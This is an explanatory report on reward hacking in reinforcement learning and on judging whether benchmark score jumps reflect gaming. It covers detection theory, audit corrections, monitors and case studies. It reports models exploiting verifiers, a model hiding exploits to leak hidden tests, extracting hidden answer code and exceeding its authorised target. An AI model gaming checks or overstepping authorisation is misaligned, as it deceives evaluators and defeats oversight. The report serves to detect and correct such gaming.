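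These predictions could improve the starting probability in the calculation above. A jump near the predicted onset deserves more suspicion than one long before it, as the first and last rows of the table show. But the simulator needs earlier runs in which a detector has labelled the gaming, so it can't predict gaming that uses a loophole nobody knows about. A threshold of one half is also late for an alarm, because most of the damage may have happened by then.

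### What makes the gamed share grow

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition for whether gaming takes over or fades in a run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The paper assumes a fixed verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0 and accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. It treats training as a continuous movement along the exact gradient of the reward.

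Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are gamed. The share of correct responses is then $p(1-q)$. Training always raises $p$ or leaves it unchanged, but correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as gamed responses replace correct ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as more responses pass. Suppose that 60% of responses pass and 30% of those are gamed. If one step raises acceptance by 1 percentage point and the gamed share by 2 points, the gain is 0.7 points and the loss is 1.2, so correctness falls by about half a point while the reward rises.

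The next question is when $q$ grows. Divide the responses into correct ones ($G$), gamed ones ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$), with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which the weights must move to make that group more common. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big],$$

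and the gamed share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

Leakage measures whether learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also pushes the model towards gaming. It can be negative, but it can also be positive. For instance, a model that learns to pay more attention to the last line of a program may become better at both honest solutions and tricks that depend on that line. Hack bias is never negative, and it grows with $q$ because gamed responses influence the gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted ones. This makes it self-reinforcing, since training favours gaming more strongly as that share rises, as long as the gradients themselves don't change.

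The smallest example has one response in each group and a separate weight for each. The leakage is then $-1$ and the hack bias is $2q$, so the gamed share grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. Take two runs that both start with 3% of responses accepted. In run A, 2% are correct and 1% are gamed, and in run B these figures are swapped. Solving the equations gives:

| Responses accepted | Gamed share of accepted responses, run A | Gamed share of accepted responses, run B |
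|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 14% | 86% |
| 99% | 2% | 98% |

The reward follows the same curve in both runs, because the verifier treats the two kinds of accepted response alike. Run A ends up almost entirely honest and run B almost entirely gamed. (The example has no KL penalty, which would pull these shares back towards the reference model's.)

The threshold needn't be one half in real networks. Moya and colleagues started runs with different gamed shares in simulated decision problems. With 10%, the reward and correctness both improved. With 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell from the start. The condition also applies only at the current moment, because the gradients change as the model learns.

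### Why the training record cannot settle the question

Moya and colleagues then prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect gaming, even when the record includes every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient. The record lacks only information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.

The proof compares two cases with the same initial model, prompts, verifier and random numbers. Every accepted response is correct in the first case, but some of those same responses are wrong in the second. At the first step, the model writes the same responses in both cases, the verifier accepts the same ones, and the algorithm makes the same update. The second step therefore starts from the same policy, and so on, which makes the two records identical at every step. A monitor that reads only these records must give the same answer in both cases. If it raises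 an alarm in 80% of gamed runs, it also raises one in 80% of the matching honest runs.

Two further results follow from the same idea:

- Even a monitor that knows some responses are gamed cannot guarantee to find out which. For any accepted response, there is a possible set of correct labels under which the monitor is wrong at least half the time.
- No correction based only on the record can guarantee to reduce gaming without also reducing correct responses. An update that does this under one set of labels does the opposite if correct and gamed responses trade places.

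The second result also applies to a KL penalty, because the penalty uses only the probabilities of the policy and the reference model. The penalty can still help if the reference model rarely games evaluations, but we can't confirm from the record that it helps.

A jump can raise the probability of gaming from 5% to 34% without contradicting the theorem, because that estimate uses prior knowledge. The theorem concerns a guarantee that holds for every set of labels compatible with the verifier. The figures of 40% and 4% represent experience from other runs, where somebody knew which responses were correct. Likewise, a reader who sees a program print a stored answer knows from the task description that it is gamed. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can rule out some sets of labels, in which case their impossibility argument may no longer apply.

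### Correcting the training with audits

An *audit* shows whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to detect gaming and to change the direction of training.

The simplest correction would push the weights in whatever direction makes the audited gamed responses less probable. This can also suppress correct responses that share features with them. In one simulation, it initially reduced both. *Projected audit correction* therefore removes the part of the push that lies along the reward gradient. If $g$ is the reward gradient and $h$ is the gradient of the probability of the audited gamed responses, the correction is

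$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. What remains is at right angles to $g$, so it doesn't alter the current rate at which acceptance grows. Accepted responses are either correct or gamed, so any probability that the correction takes from gamed responses must go to correct ones.

The theorem says that gaming falls and correctness rises at the current step if the correction is stronger than the pressure towards gaming from the reward. It also limits the gamed share over time:

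$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right).$$

Here $D$ is an upper limit on the pressure towards gaming, and $\kappa$ describes how effective the correction remains throughout training. With $D = 0.4$ and $\lambda\kappa = 2$, the gamed share eventually falls to at most 5%. The theorem assumes that the audits cover every gamed response the policy might produce. Partial audits can also work if they point in roughly the right direction, but they may not keep doing so as the policy changes.

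To test this on a language model, the researchers taught the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct, 30% gamed and 40% rejected responses. The table gives results on new prompts after 20 rounds:

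| Training | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| GRPO without audits | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted response | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, so its score looked almost perfect. The experiment confirms that the correction can work with ordinary noisy training, but the conditions were favourable because gaming was common from the start and took one simple form, and the audits were always right. Checking a quarter of accepted responses would also be expensive on a task that needs human experts. With fewer audits, the method can still estimate the right direction on average by giving each audited response more weight, but the estimate is noisier.

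### Other signals and what they assume

Several cheaper signals can add to the evidence from a jump. Each depends on some assumption about how gaming differs from honest work.

A widening gap between the proxy and an independent measure is the most direct of these signals. It works if the second measure doesn't share the first one's errors. For example, hidden tests catch a program that handles only the visible examples, but not one that exploits an ambiguity present in both sets. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared methods for detecting gaming on programming tasks where agents could hard-code answers or edit the test files. A language model judge detected unambiguous gaming very well, and hidden tests added little.

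A spike in KL divergence can come from a legitimate change of approach. Pan and colleagues tested a similar signal, the distance between each agent's actions and those of a trusted agent. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen problematic agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. One detector reached 89% on a traffic task but only 45% on the pandemic task, and each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one task. The tests were small, with 10 to 23 agents per task. A sharp rise in the gradient norm is also ambiguous, since it need not come from an error in the reward.

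Another approach is to examine the reward model's internal features. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM to keep only the features of a response that help predict human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that gamed responses lay far from the original model's responses in this feature space. They measured how far using the *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts standard deviations and adjusts for correlations between features.

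If the original responses follow a multidimensional bell curve, the distance gives the probability that a response this extreme would arise by chance. Miao and colleagues flag a response when that probability is below a threshold such as 1%, then track the share of flagged responses during training. A 1% threshold would flag about 1% of ordinary responses anyway, so only a rise well above that level is informative. The method assumes that genuine improvement produces responses with familiar features and that gaming produces responses with unfamiliar ones. It could miss an exploit that the original model already used often, or flag a good answer of a new kind.

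*Evaluator stress tests* change a response and measure how its score changes. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma alter features such as formatting while checking that the meaning stays the same. If a model's gain disappears when its headings and bullet points are removed, the gain came from how the judge scores formatting. The test only finds weaknesses involving features that somebody thought to vary.

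Akter and colleagues report that, across 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of the alarms were correct (precision) and the alarms caught 81.7% of the gaming (recall). An earlier version of the paper, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives the same figures for a set of six detectors, so the two reports aren't independent evidence. One of those detectors treats sudden reward spikes as a sign of tampering, while others compare the proxy with the true objective, which a developer usually can't measure.

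The detectors' precision would also be lower where gaming is rarer. Suppose half of the labelled episodes were gamed. The detectors would then have raised false alarms in about 23% of honest episodes. With the same error rates, about 16% of alarms would be correct if only 5% of episodes were gamed.

Finally, a detector can compare outputs from different stages of training. Wang and colleagues gave an automated agent the prompts, responses, scores and criteria from their six gamed runs, but not the two judges' separate scores. The agent compared early and late responses, guessed what the model might be exploiting and searched for the step where it began. Its best version missed the onset by 20 steps on average, although the slow layout run accounted for 82 of the 120 steps of error. Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time found no gaming in three of the six runs, and showing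 them the score didn't help. Because all six runs contained gaming, the comparison doesn't measure how often a detector raises a false alarm.

### What a random audit can establish

Audits need fewer assumptions than any of these signals. If a share $r$ of accepted responses is gamed, the probability that $n$ random audits find none is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $r$ with 95% confidence:

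| Random audits, none gamed | Upper limit on the gamed share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A hundred clean audits put the rate of gaming among accepted responses below about 3%, but not at zero. If 1% of accepted responses were gamed, a hundred audits would find none of them 37% of the time. These figures assume that the sample is random and that the auditor recognises every gamed response. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, the upper limit rises to 3.7%.

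A large jump takes fewer audits to explain, because gaming that causes a large jump must be common. If the acceptance rate jumps from 40% to 60% and gaming accounts for the whole rise, a third of accepted responses are now gamed, and ten random audits would all miss the gaming only 1.7% of the time. In the opening example, if ten audits found no gaming, the probability that gaming caused the jump would fall from 34% to about 1%. If gaming might account for only a quarter of the rise, similar confidence would require about 50 audits.

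A sample of outputs with no sign of gaming is evidence only about the policy that produced it. Most of the exploits in CHERRL spread widely within 100 steps of their onset, and the slow one never caused a jump in reward that would have prompted a check. Developers therefore need to audit at regular intervals, even when the reward curve looks smooth.

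## Does a sudden jump in a benchmark score mean gaming?

A large gain between one released model and the next seldom shows by itself whether either model gamed the test. During a training run, a developer can compare successive versions of one model on one reward. Between two releases, the training data, the software around the model and the test itself may all have changed. At least five things can produce a jump, and several often act together:

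| Cause | What changed | Check that can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Better ability | The model does the tasks better | Related tasks and new items |
| Threshold in the metric | A small gain in reliability took many tasks past a cut-off | Partial credit for the same attempts |
| Different test or set-up | The questions, answer key, tools or settings | Running both models under the same conditions |
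| Test items seen in training | The model already knew some questions or answers | Private or newly written items |
| Exploitation of the scorer | The model passes without doing the task | Reading transcripts, then rescoring |

Only the last of these causes is gaming as defined here, although a model that has memorised the answers also scores higher without being better at the task. As with reward curves, the size of a jump is weak evidence of gaming until someone has checked for the other causes.

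### How a small gain becomes a large one

Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^{50}$.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% increases the score on the 50-step tasks by 53 percentage points. The improvement is real, since the model now makes a fifth as many mistakes. It looks sudden because a task with 49 of 50 steps correct gets no credit.

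Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities that were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from all-or-nothing metrics, and that measures with partial credit gave smooth curves. But in 2024, Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks performance stayed near chance until the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing metrics don't explain every jump.

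### ARC-AGI-3: two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, reached 99.9% in September 2026. The two scores came from different *harnesses*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the scores were widely compared, including in TNW's own launch coverage.

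OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a long history.

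For Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from both kinds of harness on games that ARC Prize does not publish:

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official test | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official test | 62.7% | 99.9% |

With the standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points. The other 37 points of the headline comparison come from the change of harness. This split depends on counting the change of model first, since the gap between the models would have been different if Sol had also used the better harness. Scores also vary with the amount of reasoning. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 17.5% at the low one, so even with the same harness, a fair comparison needs matching reasoning settings or the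 best setting for each model.

Keeping a model's reasoning isn't gaming, because it doesn't exploit an error in the score. OpenAI argues that the settings match how people use its products, while ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Both are reasonable things to measure, as long as nobody compares scores between the two.

The 55-point gain looks like better ability. ARC Prize examined replays and found that Astra wrote compact notes on each game's objects, rules and planned moves. When its reasoning was kept, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which would be hard to achieve by trial and error. The gain may have looked more abrupt because recent models, as ARC Prize observed, tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. A modest improvement in understanding could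 therefore turn many failures into efficient solutions. The replays don't show how much of Astra's performance came from training on similar games.

### FrontierMath: when the answer key is wrong

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, started with 50 research-level problems. The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

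Between those dates Epoch changed both the test and the set-up. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens in November 2025, after newer models kept running out. In January 2026 it found a fault in the grader for one problem and raised the scores of several existing models. In May, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians then checked the flagged ones. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version in June addressed errors in 42% of problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Two of these are public, and the scores cover the other 41.

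The correction had a large effect on the scores of models that hadn't changed. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by an AI consultancy, compares two Tier 4 scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, about 35% on the old set and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the difference to the correction. This is barely possible. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems. If GPT-5.5 solved the same 17 again plus all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. But it would then have solved every corrected problem and only 17 of the other 29. Different settings or chance probably contributed, and the article warns that the two figures come from separate reports with wide margins of error.

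By the same arithmetic, most of the rise since the launch must come from the models and the larger token budget rather than from the correction. A score of about 5% means two or three solved problems, and adding all 12 corrected ones would give at most 15 of 41, or 37%. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of 41, so it missed at most one of the 29 or more private problems that Epoch left unchanged. The best model at the launch solved at most three of them. The gain since the revision has been smaller, as Sol solved only about six fewer problems than Astra on the new set, scoring 83.0%.

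A correct answer still doesn't guarantee that a model solved the problem as its author intended. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and the grader checks only that answer, not the reasoning behind it. Henry reports that models had solved only three Tier 4 problems by the launch, and that those solutions relied on correct assumptions without properly justifying them. Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved before. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. This is good evidence of ability on one problem, but it doesn't show how Astra reached the other 39 answers.

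### Has the model seen the questions?

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its models could in principle have an advantage on those problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* looked for this advantage in an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 private problems but only 237 of the solutions.

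| Problems | Part available to OpenAI | Part held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If the model had learned the answers in training, it should have done better on the part of the benchmark available to OpenAI. It did somewhat better there in Tiers 1–3 but much worse in Tier 4, and neither difference was statistically significant. Tier 4 has so few problems that only a very large advantage would have been detectable.

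If OpenAI never received the 20 held-back problems, memorised solutions can't explain Astra's score on them. Even if all seven problems that Epoch removed came from those 20, 13 would remain, and Astra missed at most one.

A model can also find outside help with a question it hasn't seen before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that shortened much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, ChatGPT Agent was the only model compared that had web search, and it solved 14 problems that none of the others had. Search is a legitimate research skill, but a jump in score that comes from it partly reflects a change in set-up.

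Newly written items are a more direct check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because models may have read about older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI also built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
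| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Astra still outscores Sol on the new items, which supports a real gain in ability, but both models score far lower than on the original test. Earlier exposure may have inflated the original results, or the recent vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. Telling these explanations apart would require old and new items of equal difficulty. OpenAI also built and ran the new test itself.

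### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

The independent evaluator METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The time horizon is very sensitive to reliability. In the earlier example, a model with 95% reliability per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps, while one with 99% reliability has the same chance of finishing one of about 69 steps.

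When METR (2026) evaluated Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

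| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in three attempts, failing in four and cheating in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those attempts are left out and 60% if they count as successes. Only the last figure is above 50%, so whether the task falls within the model's horizon depends on how cheating is scored.

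None of the three rules gives a neutral estimate of ability. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly, which may be wrong. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

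METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. From other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The lowest figure fits that view, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes it as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

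This case has the clearest evidence of gaming of those discussed here, because METR identified specific exploits. A reported horizon of 270 hours would have come mostly from these exploits. It is still unknown how well Sol would do if it had no way to cheat. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two models tested with different instructions may score differently for that reason alone.

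A fall in cheating can also distort comparisons. If exploits count as successes, a newer model that cheats less than its predecessor would appear to have improved less than it has. OpenAI reports that, on a difficult or impossible hacking task, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

### A higher score from a new prompt

A score can jump without any training. Wahi describes a production system in which an optimisation procedure revised the instructions for a model that looked for defects, and another model judged its explanations. After one revision, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The precision of its defect reports (the share that were real) didn't change.

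The evidence points to exploitation of the scorer. If the model had become better at recognising real defects, its precision should also have risen. But precision doesn't account for defects the model failed to report, and clearer explanations could have helped readers even if the verdicts stayed the same. Comparing the content of the explanations separately from their wording could show whether that content had improved.

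No limit on training updates would have prevented this, because the model's weights stayed the same. Prompts are easier to inspect than weights, but Wahi notes that a one-line instruction can change behaviour a lot, while a long addition may change it very little. A cap on the number of edited words therefore has the same weakness as a cap on weight changes.

### Does the gain carry over to other tasks?

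If a model has really become more capable, it should usually improve on related tests that share neither the questions nor the scorer. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
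| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

Astra leads on more than FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, but it remains behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A reader who knew only the ARC-AGI-3 scores would have expected a more uniform advance.

A small gain on another test can be misleading if the older model already scored near the maximum, because little room was left to improve. Astra beat Sol by only 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but Sol had already scored 94.6%. On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra scored 64.6% to Sol's 22.4%. It is easiest to judge whether an improvement carries over to other tests when the older model scored in the middle of the range on them.

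A related test can also rule out an explanation for a jump. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) collects 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. There are no published solutions to memorise, and a correct guess without a proof gets no credit. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two, or 3%. Those two successes are hard to explain by exposure or numerical shortcuts. The Erdős problems are much harder than those in FrontierMath, so the low score doesn't mean that the FrontierMath result was gamed.

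### When does a change require new safety tests?

A company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities must decide how large a later change has to be before it tests again. Several safety frameworks have set such a trigger, mostly in terms of *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms:

| Framework | Trigger for new evaluations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (December 2023) | More than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
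| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | A gain on automated tests equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and related improvements |

All three companies have since revised these documents. The first two triggers measure what went into a model. Anthropic's comes closer to measuring capability, although it expresses the gain in units of compute. None of the three measures how much the model's behaviour has changed, as KL divergence would.

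A trigger based on compute alone would have missed the new settings that tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, because they involved no training. A trigger based on benchmark scores would have caught that change, but it could also have responded to the FrontierMath correction, which raised GPT-5.5's score without changing the model. To avoid such false alarms, a company would have to rerun the last tested model on the same version of the test with the same software.

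It also matters which earlier model a new one is compared with, because small updates add up, as they do under limits on divergence. Four updates that each increase effective compute by half together multiply it about fivefold, though none reaches a twofold threshold on its own. Anthropic's 2024 policy compared a new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so small updates counted towards the total.
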